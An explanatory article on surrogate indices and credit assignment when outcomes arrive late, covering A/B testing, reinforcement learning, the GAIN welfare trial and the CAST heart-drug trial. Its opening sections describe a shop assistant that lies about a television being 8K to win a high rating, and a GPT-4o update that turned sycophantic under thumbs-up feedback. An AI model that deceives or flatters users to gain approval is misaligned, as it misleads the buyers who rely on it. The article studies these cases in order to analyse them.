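# Surrogate metrics and credit assignment when outcomes arrive late

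## Why late outcomes are hard to learn from

People often have to judge a decision long before its results are in. A streaming service that redesigns its home page this week wants to know whether subscribers will still be paying next year, and a doctor who picks a drug today cares whether the patient will be alive in five years. The late result that matters is called the *long-term outcome*. Since people can't always wait for it, statisticians, economists and the engineers of online services look for a *surrogate*, an earlier measurement they can use instead. Computer scientists met the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error on numerical feedback. The feedback often comes only at the end of a long chain of actions, and working out how much each action contributed to it is called *credit assignment*.

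*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a buyer who wants an 8K television from an online shop that has none. If the shop's chat assistant admits this, the buyer has nothing to buy, but if it falsely claims that one of the sets is 8K, the buyer is pleased and will probably give a high rating if asked for one as the chat closes. If the set takes a week to arrive, the buyer discovers the problem after the rating has entered the shop's records and perhaps the training data for the next version of the assistant. As far as Liang and colleagues know, companies that train such assistants on user feedback use the buyer's immediate satisfaction, not whether the purchase turned out to suit the buyer.

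### Delay, sparsity and attribution

*Delay* means the result arrives after the next decision. While the television is in transit, the shop's assistant keeps answering other buyers. If it tends to invent features, it continues to do so because no correction has come back yet.

*Sparsity* means there are few results for many actions. A twenty-turn chat may yield one purchase, which is kept or returned, and many chats yield none. Language-model agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their output, are an extreme case. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that their runs usually take 10 to more than 100 turns. It cites one software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). If the only feedback on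 such a run is pass or fail, it carries at most one bit of information, which the training method has to use to assign credit across everything the agent did.

*Attribution* is hard when many causes lie between an action and its result. If the buyer returns the television, the assistant may have misled them, but the courier may also have cracked the screen, or a rival shop may have cut its price. Within the chat, it is also hard to tell which of the twenty answers led to the return. Simple training methods give every step the same share of the final reward, so, as Zhang points out, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct steps after it. Useless steps can also get credit. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) give a toy example in which the first move alone decides whether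 the program wins. The later moves change nothing, but every winning run includes some. They trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 of the "vast number of internal decisions" behind each success.

Delay, sparse feedback and unclear causes often occur together, but fixing one may not fix the others. With a lottery ticket, the only problem is the long delay, since there is one action and one draw. A coding agent may receive its pass or fail result within the hour, so delay hardly matters, but the feedback is severely sparse. A shop that changes its prices and page layout on the same morning may see plenty of sales by noon but be unable to tell which change produced them.

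### What a randomised experiment settles

For a single change there is a standard way to deal with attribution. In a *randomised experiment*, which online companies usually call an A/B test, a chance mechanism sends each user to either the old version or the new one. Couriers, rival shops and the buyers' own tempers then affect both groups alike on average, and whatever difference remains comes from the change, give or take luck. That difference is the *treatment effect*:

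$$\tau = E[Y \text{ with the change}] - E[Y \text{ without it}]$$

Here $Y$ is the measurement of interest and $E$ is an average over users. If 6.0% of buyers return their purchase after talking to the old assistant and 5.4% after talking to the new one, the estimated treatment effect on returns is −0.6 percentage points.

Comparing users who happened to behave differently is a much weaker method. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, explains that people who are more active on a platform this week are also more likely to be there months later, partly because they have more free time, which no change to the product will give them.

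Randomisation does not solve the problem of delay, however. A randomised test can only compare outcomes that have arrived by the day it ends, and companies run many tests and end them quickly. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. They cite more than 25,000 for Booking.com, about 100,000 for Microsoft and hundreds of thousands for Meta. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) puts Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft at over 20,000 a year, but warns that such counts are rough because a test that grows from 1% of users to 5% and then to 10% can count as one experiment or as three. Even so, the numbers have clearly grown. *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (Gupta, Kohavi and colleagues, 2019) reported that thirteen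 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, had together tested more than 100,000 treatments in a year, and Microsoft alone now reports about that many tests.

Sigerson and colleagues say that experiments typically run for three days to three months, and quote the 2019 finding that most experiments in the industry ran for two weeks or less. Kohavi and colleagues likewise say that the final decision usually rests on one or two weeks of data. A social network may have its answer in under a week, while a travel site has to wait longer because people rarely book trips. But companies track the business results they care about by the quarter or the year, and everyone at the workshop agreed that ordinary experiments cannot run long enough to observe these results.

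At least seven platforms have run single-feature tests of three months or more, but it would be hard to run every test that long. A company that starts 25,000 two-week tests a year has about 960 running at any time. If each lasted six months, it would have 12,500, all drawing on the same users. Tests also need a lot of users, because halving the size of the effect that a test can detect takes four times as many people. Kohavi and colleagues describe experiments on more than a million users as common at Bing, Google and LinkedIn. About two-thirds of the ideas these companies tested did not improve their target metric, and for search engines the share was 80 to 90%. Few managers would want to wait six months to learn that an idea had failed.

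A short test can miss most of a change's effect. Workshop participants said that on social media, a change in content ranking can affect the number of daily users with a "half-life" of around a month, meaning the effect takes that long to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%. The standard problem for Sigerson and colleagues is therefore to predict a ranking change's effect on daily active users over six months from seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits.

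### Rewards, returns and values

An A/B test compares a few versions of a product. A learning system has to choose among a great many actions, one after another, and reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for this, which Pignatelli and colleagues set out. The program is the *agent*. At each step it observes something of the *state* of its surroundings, takes an action, and may receive a *reward*, which is simply a number. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions. One run from start to finish, such as a chat together with the purchase that follows, is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step $t$ to the end of the episode at $T$, usually with later rewards counting for less:

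$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*, and shrinking late rewards in this way is called *discounting*. The exact value of $\gamma$ matters a great deal when the only reward comes at the end. For example, a reward of 1 that is 64 steps away adds 0.53 to the return at the present step if $\gamma = 0.99$, but only about 0.001 if $\gamma = 0.9$, which is negligible for training.

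The agent cannot see its return in advance, but it can estimate the average. The *value function* gives the return to expect from a state $s$ if the agent keeps to its policy $\pi$:

$$v^{\pi}(s) = E_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

In the shop example, the reward is +1 if the buyer keeps the television and −1 if they return it, with no discounting. If 70% of the buyers who reach a certain point in the chat keep the television, the value of that point is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the assistant's next answer takes the buyer to a point from which 90% keep it, the value rises to 0.8, which gives the learning algorithm a sign of progress a week before the parcel arrives.

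A value function thus predicts the late result from present facts, much as a surrogate does, and it has a similar weakness. The 70% comes from finished episodes, under the policy the assistant followed at the time. Once the assistant starts to talk differently, buyers may reach the same point in the chat with different beliefs about the television, and the 70% may no longer hold.

### How ratings become a reward

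All of this requires a reward. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but advice has no such score, so developers build a reward from people's opinions. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Zhang credits InstructGPT, a 2022 language model from OpenAI, and its successors with establishing RLHF for language models.

It begins with comparisons. Evaluators look at two responses and pick the one they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to give a higher number to the preferred response. In the usual formulation the chance that an evaluator prefers response A to response B depends on the gap between their two scores:

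$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores 1 point higher, it has a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the evaluators' choices. The assistant then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the assistant's policy towards responses with higher scores. Liang and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. They also try direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

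Reward models are attractive because they let developers quickly score as many new responses as they like, without asking evaluators or waiting for outcomes. But the scores can be no better informed than the evaluators were when they made their choices. An *immediate rating*, one that an evaluator gives before knowing the consequences, is partly a forecast. A buyer who gives five stars at the end of a chat about a television is guessing that it will suit them, based largely on what the assistant has just said about it.

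Clicks from ordinary users can also enter training. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was sycophantic, too ready to flatter and agree. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI's early view was that together they had caused the harm, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed.

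### Three responses

One response to late outcomes is to predict them early. Kohavi and colleagues give the example of a service with a 30-day free trial, where use and satisfaction in the first few days can be a good indication of who will pay. A prediction that combines several such surrogates into one number is called a *surrogate index*. Another response is to learn from outcomes that have partly arrived, so that the buyers who unpacked their televisions on Tuesday already count while the others are still waiting for theirs. A third is to wait for the result and then trace it back to the actions that caused it, so that the false claim at turn 3 is blamed and the accurate answers around it are not. Prediction mostly shortens the wait, whereas tracing the result back is meant to address sparsity and attribution and still requires waiting.

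Does a system trained on immediate ratings learn *approval gaming*, which means raising an evaluator's approval without improving what that approval should track? If so, how much of the damage can be repaired by ratings given after the consequences?

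## How a surrogate index is built and what it assumes

Suppose a streaming service tests a new home page for two weeks, and people watch for more hours but come back on fewer days. The service has to decide which change matters more for keeping subscribers. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, weigh such changes using data on other people whose long-term outcomes are already known. Their method uses these data to predict the long-term outcome from all the surrogates together. This prediction is the surrogate index, and the treatment effect on it serves as an estimate of the treatment effect on the long-term outcome. Chen and Ritzwoller (2022), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, list some early studies that used the method to estimate how free tuition affects college completion, how a monitoring technology affects farmers' revenue in Paraguay,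 and how changes to Twitter affect how much people use it.

### From two datasets to one estimate

The method needs two datasets because no single one contains the treatment, the surrogates and the long-term outcome for the same people. The *experimental dataset* records which test participants got the new home page and every participant's surrogates, but it ends before the long-term outcome arrives. The *observational dataset* covers other people, usually from an earlier period. It records their surrogates and long-term outcomes but not the treatment, which often did not exist at the time. Both datasets may also contain background characteristics, such as age or past spending, that the treatment cannot have changed.

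The analyst first uses the observational dataset to fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the surrogates and background characteristics. She then uses the model to forecast the missing outcome for every participant in the experiment. Finally, she subtracts the control group's average forecast from the treatment group's.

In symbols, let $Y$ be the long-term outcome, $S$ the surrogates, $X$ the background characteristics and $W$ the treatment, with $W=1$ for treated participants and $W=0$ for the control group. The surrogate index is the average outcome in the observational dataset among people with given surrogates and characteristics:

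$$\mu(s,x) = E_{\text{obs}}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

If a coin toss decided who got the treatment, the estimate is the difference between two averages of this index in the experiment:

$$\tau_{\text{index}} = E_{\text{exp}}[\,\mu(S,X) \mid W=1\,] - E_{\text{exp}}[\,\mu(S,X) \mid W=0\,]$$

If the chance of treatment depended on background characteristics, the analyst compares treated and untreated people who share those characteristics and then averages the results.

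A linear prediction makes the arithmetic very simple. If the index is $\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 S_1 + \dots + \gamma_k S_k$, and $\tau_j$ is the treatment effect on surrogate $j$, then

$$\tau_{\text{index}} = \gamma_1 \tau_1 + \gamma_2 \tau_2 + \dots + \gamma_k \tau_k$$

So the analyst multiplies the effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's regression coefficient and adds up the products.

Here is an invented example. The streaming service takes last year's subscribers and looks up how many hours a week each of them watched early on, on how many days a week they came back, and whether they still subscribed twelve months later. A regression gives

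$$\text{predicted chance of staying} = 0.50 + 0.02 \times \text{hours} + 0.05 \times \text{return days}$$

A subscriber who watches for 10 hours and returns on 4 days gets a forecast of 0.90. In the test of the new home page, the control group averages 6.0 hours and 3.0 return days, which gives 0.770. The treatment group averages 6.3 hours and 3.1 days, which gives 0.781. The predicted gain in retention is therefore 1.1 percentage points, and the coefficients give the same answer directly:

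$$0.02 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.006 + 0.005 = 0.011$$

If return days had fallen by 0.2 instead, the sum would be 0.006 − 0.010 = −0.004, and the service would forecast a loss of 0.4 points despite the extra viewing.

The prediction doesn't have to be linear. An extra hour of viewing may change the predicted outcome a lot for someone who watches two hours a week and hardly at all for someone who watches thirty. In that case, the shortcut with average effects no longer works, and the analyst has to predict each participant's outcome separately before averaging. The analyst can use any prediction method, including machine learning.

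People in industry use the term "surrogate index" more loosely. Sigerson and colleagues found that their workshop participants used it for almost any formula that turned short-run effects into a long-run estimate. The simplest is an *autosurrogate*, which uses the short-term effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-term effect on that same metric.

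### What has to be true

Under three assumptions, the effect on the index equals the effect on the long-term outcome. It is easiest to see where each of them enters by following the treatment group's average through the calculation. Write $Y(1)$ for the outcome that a participant would have with the treatment, and leave out background characteristics for brevity:

$$\begin{aligned}
E_{\text{exp}}[Y(1)] &= E_{\text{exp}}[\,Y \mid W=1\,] && \text{(unconfounded treatment)}\\
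&= E_{\text{exp}}\big[\,E_{\text{exp}}[Y \mid S, W=1] \,\big|\, W=1\,\big] && \text{(averaging in two stages)}\\
&= E_{\text{exp}}\big[\,E_{\text{exp}}[Y \mid S] \,\big|\, W=1\,\big] && \text{(surrogacy)}\\
&= E_{\text{exp}}[\,\mu(S) \mid W=1\,] && \text{(comparability)}
\end{aligned}$$

The same steps work for the control group, and subtracting one result from the other gives $\tau_{\text{index}}$.

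*Unconfounded treatment* means that, among people with the same background characteristics, those who got the treatment would have fared no better or worse without it than those who didn't get it. Random assignment guarantees this, so it is rarely disputed in an A/B test.

The *surrogacy assumption* means that once an analyst knows the surrogates, the treatment tells her nothing more about the long-term outcome:

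$$Y \perp W \mid S, X$$

The symbol $\perp$ stands for independence. The assumption is that two otherwise similar subscribers who both watch for eight hours over three days are, on average, equally likely to stay, even if one has the old home page and the other has the new one. It fails if the new page also irritates people into leaving without changing their hours or return days.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this condition in 1989 for clinical trials, where he wanted a surrogate that could replace the real endpoint in a hypothesis test. If a trial showed that a drug changed the surrogate, doctors should be able to conclude that it also changed survival. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists his criteria. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the endpoint, the endpoint must depend on the surrogate, and the surrogate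 must account for the treatment's whole effect on the endpoint. Only the last requirement, the independence condition above, matters for a surrogate index.

Medical statisticians have generally found it too demanding. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes it as a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for planning trials, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. A marker may also meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another, as the carotid paper points out. So if a streaming service has found hours and return days adequate for judging home pages, it can't assume they will also be adequate for judging a price rise.

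Surrogacy can fail even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, show that this can happen when something unmeasured influences both the surrogates and the outcome. David McKenzie, in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, gives an example based on his work on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Suppose 30% of women always work, 20% work only when they have the subsidy, and 50% never work. At age 23, half of the subsidised women have jobs, against 30% of the control group. By age 30, the subsidy has long since ended and 30% of both groups have jobs. The subsidy has no effect of its own on work at 30, yet surrogacy fails. Of the women who had jobs at 23, everyone in the control group still works at 30, but only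 60% of the subsidised group do, because the subsidy changed which women were in work at 23.

Athey and colleagues want many surrogates because a single one may capture only part of a treatment's effect. A smaller class may raise a child's later earnings partly through better test scores and partly through social skills that tests don't measure, so an index built on test scores alone would miss part of the effect. Adding a measure of social skills makes the surrogacy assumption more plausible, though no number of surrogates guarantees that it holds. Several imperfect measures of the same thing can also help. For example, a written and an oral exam together usually leave less bias than either alone.

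The *comparability assumption* means that people with the same surrogates and background characteristics have the same long-term outcomes, on average, in both datasets. Athey and colleagues say that earlier work on surrogates relied on this assumption without stating it, because it took the link between surrogate and outcome as given. McKenzie would worry about the assumption if someone evaluated a job-training programme in Guatemala using Mexican social security records to link early employment to later employment. The link can also change over time. If a cheaper rival has opened since last year, eight hours of viewing may no longer predict the same long-term outcome. The observational dataset also has to contain people like those in the experiment. If the new page persuades some subscribers to watch for sixty hours a week and nobody did so last year, the forecast for them is an extrapolation.

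If the observational dataset also shows who received the treatment, the analyst can avoid the surrogacy assumption and let the treatment affect the long-term outcome directly. But people in that dataset may have chosen the treatment for themselves. Chen and Ritzwoller explain that the analyst must then assume that any hidden differences between choosers and non-choosers affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term outcomes. *Long-Term Quantile Treatment Effects with Combined Experimental and Observational Data* (2026) calls surrogacy the stronger of the two assumptions. A service testing a home page that nobody has used before has no such treatment records, so it has to rely on surrogacy.

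### Why the two datasets cannot test the assumptions

To check surrogacy, an analyst would test whether outcomes differ between treated and untreated people with the same surrogates. She can't do this because the experimental dataset doesn't record outcomes and the observational dataset doesn't record treatments. She can't check comparability either, because she would need outcomes from the experiment to compare with those in the observational dataset.

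Suppose two streaming services have identical records. At the first, the new page affects retention only through hours and return days, and the true gain is 1.1 points. At the second, the page also makes subscribers feel cheated, and 3% of them leave at the end of the year because of it, so the true effect is a loss of about 2 points. The test ended before anyone left, and last year's subscribers never saw the page, so the records don't show this difference and both services calculate a gain of 1.1 points. Athey and colleagues prove that, whatever the experimental and historical data look like, some complete set of facts fits them and satisfies all three assumptions, so the data can never show that the assumptions are jointly false.

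Later data can contradict these assumptions. An analyst can wait a few months, treat a later surrogate as though it were the long-term outcome, predict the effect on it from the earlier surrogates, and compare the prediction with the experimental result. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) recommend this check in the first version of *The Surrogate Index*, especially when the surrogates are early values of the long-term outcome itself, such as employment in successive quarters. Even if the prediction matches the result at that point, it may not do so over a longer period.

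### Other ways to calculate the estimate

The 2025 paper gives four estimators, one of which averages forecasts. Another averages the real outcomes in the observational dataset. The analyst first estimates the *surrogate score*, the chance that a participant with given surrogates was in the treatment group. Suppose that in an evenly split experiment, 60% of the participants who watched for ten hours had the new page. A person in the observational dataset who watched for ten hours then counts 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times in an average meant to resemble the treatment group, and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times in one meant to resemble the control group. The estimate is the difference between the two weighted averages. A further weight corrects for differences between the experiment and the observational dataset in how common each surrogate value is.

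A third estimator combines the forecasts with the weights. It is *doubly robust*, meaning that with enough data it gives the right answer if either the forecasting model or the model behind the weights is correct. Chen and Ritzwoller corrected a mistake in an earlier version of this formula by Athey and colleagues. In a simulation based on an anti-poverty programme, Chen and Ritzwoller found that their doubly robust estimators were more accurate than some that relied on forecasts alone.

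The fourth method uses matching and requires no model. For each treated participant, the analyst finds an untreated one with a similar background. She then matches each of the two to someone in the observational dataset with similar surrogates and background characteristics. The difference between these matches' long-term outcomes is the estimated effect for that participant, and she averages it over everyone in the experiment.

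Athey and colleagues show that with unlimited data and correct models, all four give the same number whether or not surrogacy and comparability hold. If the four agree in practice, that suggests the models fit the data well, but it is no evidence that hours and return days capture everything the new page does.

### The GAIN experiment

Athey and colleagues tested the method on an experiment whose long-term results were already known. Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) was a California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In the late 1980s the research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it in six counties, and later researchers had nine years (36 quarters) of records for four of them. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in the control group. Only 22% of the Riverside participants had worked in the quarter before the trial. Riverside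 urged people to take any job they could find, whereas the other sites put more emphasis on training.

Athey and colleagues used Riverside as the experiment and set aside its long-term outcomes. They used Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, with 13,725 people in total, as the observational dataset and left out the information on who had been in the programme. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. The main long-term outcome was the share of the 36 quarters in which a person worked. In the actual experiment, the programme raised this share by an estimated 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The *standard error* measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance from one sample to the next.

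The table shows the results for employment, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The plain average, an autosurrogate, is the programme's effect on employment in the early quarters alone. The two columns on the right show tests that Athey and colleagues could run only because they had the hidden data.

| Quarters used | Plain average | Surrogate index | Programme effect that the surrogates miss | Gap between Riverside and the other sites |
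|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (1.3) | 1.1 (0.3) | 5.2 (1.0) | 0.8 (0.5) |
| 3 | 10.4 (1.1) | 4.2 (0.4) | 2.4 (0.9) | −0.6 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 (1.0) | 6.1 (0.6) | 0.4 (0.8) | −1.1 (0.4) |
| 12 | 10.8 (1.0) | 6.5 (0.7) | −0.4 (0.6) | −1.5 (0.3) |
| 24 | 8.5 (1.0) | 6.4 (0.9) | −0.5 (0.3) | −0.5 (0.1) |

With six quarters of data, the index gave 6.1 points, close to the true effect of 6.4, while the plain average gave 11.7. The programme's effect on employment was large in the first years but faded later, so assuming that the early effect would last would have overestimated the benefit by more than 80%. Even with 24 quarters of data, the plain average was still 2 points too high. Other estimators were close to the index at six quarters, with 6.3 for the surrogate score and 6.5 for the doubly robust method. The pattern was similar for earnings. The true effect was $249 a quarter, and with six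 quarters of data the index gave $239 and the plain average $327.

With surrogates from only the first quarter, the index gave just 1.1 points. The programme had barely started to move people into work by then, and a person's first quarter was apparently a poor predictor of the following nine years. The first version of the paper found that employment in almost any single quarter was a badly biased surrogate. Employment fluctuated too much for one quarter to predict a person's later employment, and an index over several quarters gave most weight to the latest one.

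The six-quarter match looks slightly better than it is, because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the long-term outcome and the index uses their observed values. Only the other 30 quarters are forecast. If the programme raised employment by 11.7 points in the first six quarters and by 6.4 over all 36, the later effect must have averaged about 5.3 points, and the index implies about 5.0. That is still an impressive forecast from a year and a half of data, but a difference of a few tenths doesn't mean much either way. Athey and colleagues say the index should reproduce the experimental result exactly when all 36 quarters are used as surrogates, yet their table gives 5.8, perhaps because of how the estimator adjusts for background characteristics.

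### Where the extra precision comes from

At six quarters the standard error of the index estimate was 0.6 points, half the 1.2 points for the experiment with the complete nine years of data. The index estimate was more precise because much of what happens to people after the first 18 months, such as illness or a factory closure, has nothing to do with the programme. These events add noise to a comparison of actual outcomes but not to a comparison of forecasts. In a simple randomised experiment with a very large observational dataset, surrogates that explain a quarter of the variation in the outcome halve the standard error, because the square root of one quarter is one half.

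The size of the precision gain in GAIN is a little uncertain. The abstract of the 2025 paper reports a 35% reduction in standard errors, which matches the first version's figures of 0.7 and 1.1. The newer results suggest a reduction of 40 to 50%, depending on which of two reported standard errors, 1.0 or 1.2, is used for the plain 36-quarter comparison. In the 2019 version, Athey and colleagues even concluded that an evaluator would do better to discard the later employment data.

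That advice is sound only if surrogacy holds. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* that when everyone's long-term outcome is available, surrogates by themselves add no precision to the best estimate of the average effect. All of the gain comes from assuming that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates. The gain is larger when the surrogates leave more of the outcome unexplained, so a strong predictor may add less precision than a weak one. The standard error measures only chance variation, not error from false assumptions. In GAIN, the one-quarter estimate had the smallest standard error of all the index estimates in the table, 0.3, but was the furthest from the truth.

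Liu and colleagues propose a procedure for researchers who have some long-term outcomes and several candidate sets of surrogates. It starts from an estimate that doesn't assume surrogacy. It then considers estimates that do, each with a different set of surrogates, and picks the one with the smallest estimated error, counting both bias and noise. This can keep a researcher from trusting a bad set of surrogates, but it can't help a company that has to decide before any long-term outcomes arrive.

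### Did the assumptions hold in GAIN?

Athey and colleagues had the hidden outcomes, so they could test surrogacy directly. They predicted each Riverside participant's long-term employment from the early surrogates and background characteristics, then checked whether knowing who had been in the programme improved the prediction. With surrogates from a single quarter, it helped a great deal. The surrogates missed 5.2 points of the programme's effect, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the index's 1.1 and the true 6.4. With six quarters, the missed effect was only 0.4 points, well within its standard error of 0.8. A real effect of a point or so could still have gone undetected, but the data showed no sign of a serious violation.

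The comparability assumption had less support. People in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same six quarters of surrogates and the same background characteristics. This gap is three times its standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance. It may have caused little bias, because a gap that is the same for everyone disappears when the analyst subtracts the control group from the treatment group. The gap biases the estimate only if it varies with the surrogates that the programme changed.

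The estimate depends heavily on both assumptions. If Athey and colleagues drop surrogacy and use only the fact that a person either works or doesn't, the effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points with six quarters of data. If they drop comparability instead, the range is −7.6 to +19.4.

The test was also easier than a real application would be. The other three sites ran versions of the same programme during the same nine years, so the two datasets shared a state, an economy and a type of participant. An evaluator who wanted an answer after 18 months would have needed people with nine complete years of records, starting at least seven and a half years before the trial. She would also not have known to stop at six quarters. The estimate rose from 4.7 points with four quarters to 5.5 with five, and she could not have learned from the two datasets that it was about to level off. In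 2019 Athey and colleagues suggested checking the index by comparing its forecasts with the experiment's own results as they came in. A six-quarter index tracked the actual effects closely at two, three and four years, and they judged that an evaluator could have trusted it after three or four years instead of waiting all nine.

As a further check in the 2019 version, Athey and colleagues fitted the index on the treatment group in Riverside, where six quarters gave 6.7 points. They then applied the same coefficients to the other three sites, which they had not analyzed until then. The index correctly predicted that Riverside would have by far the largest employment effect. It also predicted that Los Angeles would have the smallest effect on earnings, with Alameda and San Diego in between.

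Four sites of a single programme can't show how well an index would do for another kind of training, let alone for a home page. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices, which would record the smallest set of surrogates that has matched long-term results across several studies. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) has a similar aim for medicine. It adapts the methods statisticians already use to judge a single surrogate across many trials and applies them to an estimated index.

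## Why a good predictor can be a bad surrogate

Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried the drugs, and one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those patients were then randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo. The table shows the results for two of the three drugs after an average of ten months.

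| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients who took them. The death rate was 2.5 times the placebo rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial.

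Extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. A measure can be a good predictor just by identifying which patients are in danger, but a surrogate has the much harder job of showing how that danger changes when a treatment changes the surrogate.

Researchers often draw such problems as diagrams in which an arrow means that one thing causes another. The diagram for a sound surrogate has only two arrows, one from the treatment to the surrogate and one from the surrogate to the outcome. A surrogate can fail because there is another arrow, or because one of the effects is stronger or weaker in a new population.

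### Effects that bypass the surrogate

In the simplest failure, the treatment affects the outcome directly, without going through the surrogate. The streaming service's new home page would have done this if it made subscribers feel cheated without changing how much they watched.

A direct effect doesn't always make a surrogate useless. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* considers a treatment with a long-term risk of lethal toxicity. If the risk is unrelated to how much the surrogate improves, the toxicity reduces the survival gain by a fixed amount, and patients whose surrogate improves more still gain more. If the risk grows in proportion to the benefit, even a large improvement in the surrogate may not lengthen life. For example, if each step of improvement adds two months of life and the accompanying toxicity takes two months away, the surrogate still predicts survival among untreated patients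 but is useless for judging this treatment.

The heart drugs probably also did harm in some way other than by suppressing the extra beats. They more than doubled the death rate, and if the beats were merely a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would not have changed it. The other possibility is that suppressing the beats was itself dangerous.

### A hidden common cause

A surrogate can mislead even if the treatment affects the outcome entirely through it, as with the wage subsidies in Jordan. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming service. In the diagram, viewers' free time is a hidden box with arrows to both viewing hours and retention.

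Suppose an extra hour of viewing a week raises a subscriber's chance of staying by $\beta$ = 0.5 percentage points. An extra hour of free time adds $a$ = 0.5 hours of viewing and also raises the chance of staying by $b$ = 1 point in other ways. If free time has variance $\sigma_U^2$ = 16 and everything else that affects viewing has variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ = 4, a regression of retention on viewing gives

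$$\text{slope} = \beta + b\,\frac{a\,\sigma_U^2}{a^2\sigma_U^2 + \sigma_\eta^2} = 0.5 + 1 \times \frac{8}{8} = 1.5$$

People who watch an hour more also have an hour more free time on average, so the regression's estimate for viewing combines the effects of both. If a new page adds one hour of viewing for everyone, the analyst forecasts a gain of 1.5 points, three times the true gain of 0.5. More data of the same kind would make her more certain of the 1.5-point forecast without correcting it.

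The surrogacy assumption also fails here. Among subscribers who watch ten hours, those with the new page watch one of those hours because of it. They therefore have less free time than those with the old page, in this example an hour less on average, and are 1 point less likely to stay. At equal hours, the page looks harmful even though it only helps. Viewing is a *collider* because arrows from two causes, the page and free time, meet at it. When an analyst compares people with the same value of a collider, its causes become related, even if a coin toss decided one of them.

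A company that has already run many experiments may be able to avoid this problem. In each past test, random assignment made free time roughly equal in the two groups, so if viewing rose in one of them, any resulting rise in retention came from the test. The company can compare these changes across tests to estimate how much an extra hour of viewing raises retention. Economists call this using the past treatments as *instrumental variables*.

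But most online tests barely change viewing, so chance differences between groups matter a great deal. A group that happens to have slightly more free time will show both more viewing and better retention, which again distorts the estimate. Running more tests of the same size doesn't remove this bias. Bibaut and colleagues remove it by splitting each group at random and comparing the viewing of one part with the retention of another, because the chance differences in the two parts are independent. They prove that under their assumptions the estimate approaches the truth as the number of tests grows, and they tried the method on simulated tests with 100 users per group. One assumption is that an extra hour of viewing affects retention about equally for people who respond differently to the treatment, which may well be false.

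### A changed link between surrogate and outcome

The strength of an arrow can also differ between the old data and the new experiment. For example, an extra hour of viewing may have gone with a 2-point gain in retention last year, but only a 1-point gain now that a cheaper rival has opened. A new page that adds 0.3 hours of viewing would then raise retention by 0.3 points through viewing, not the 0.6 predicted from last year's data. In the diagram, this difference adds a box for the population, with an arrow to the outcome.

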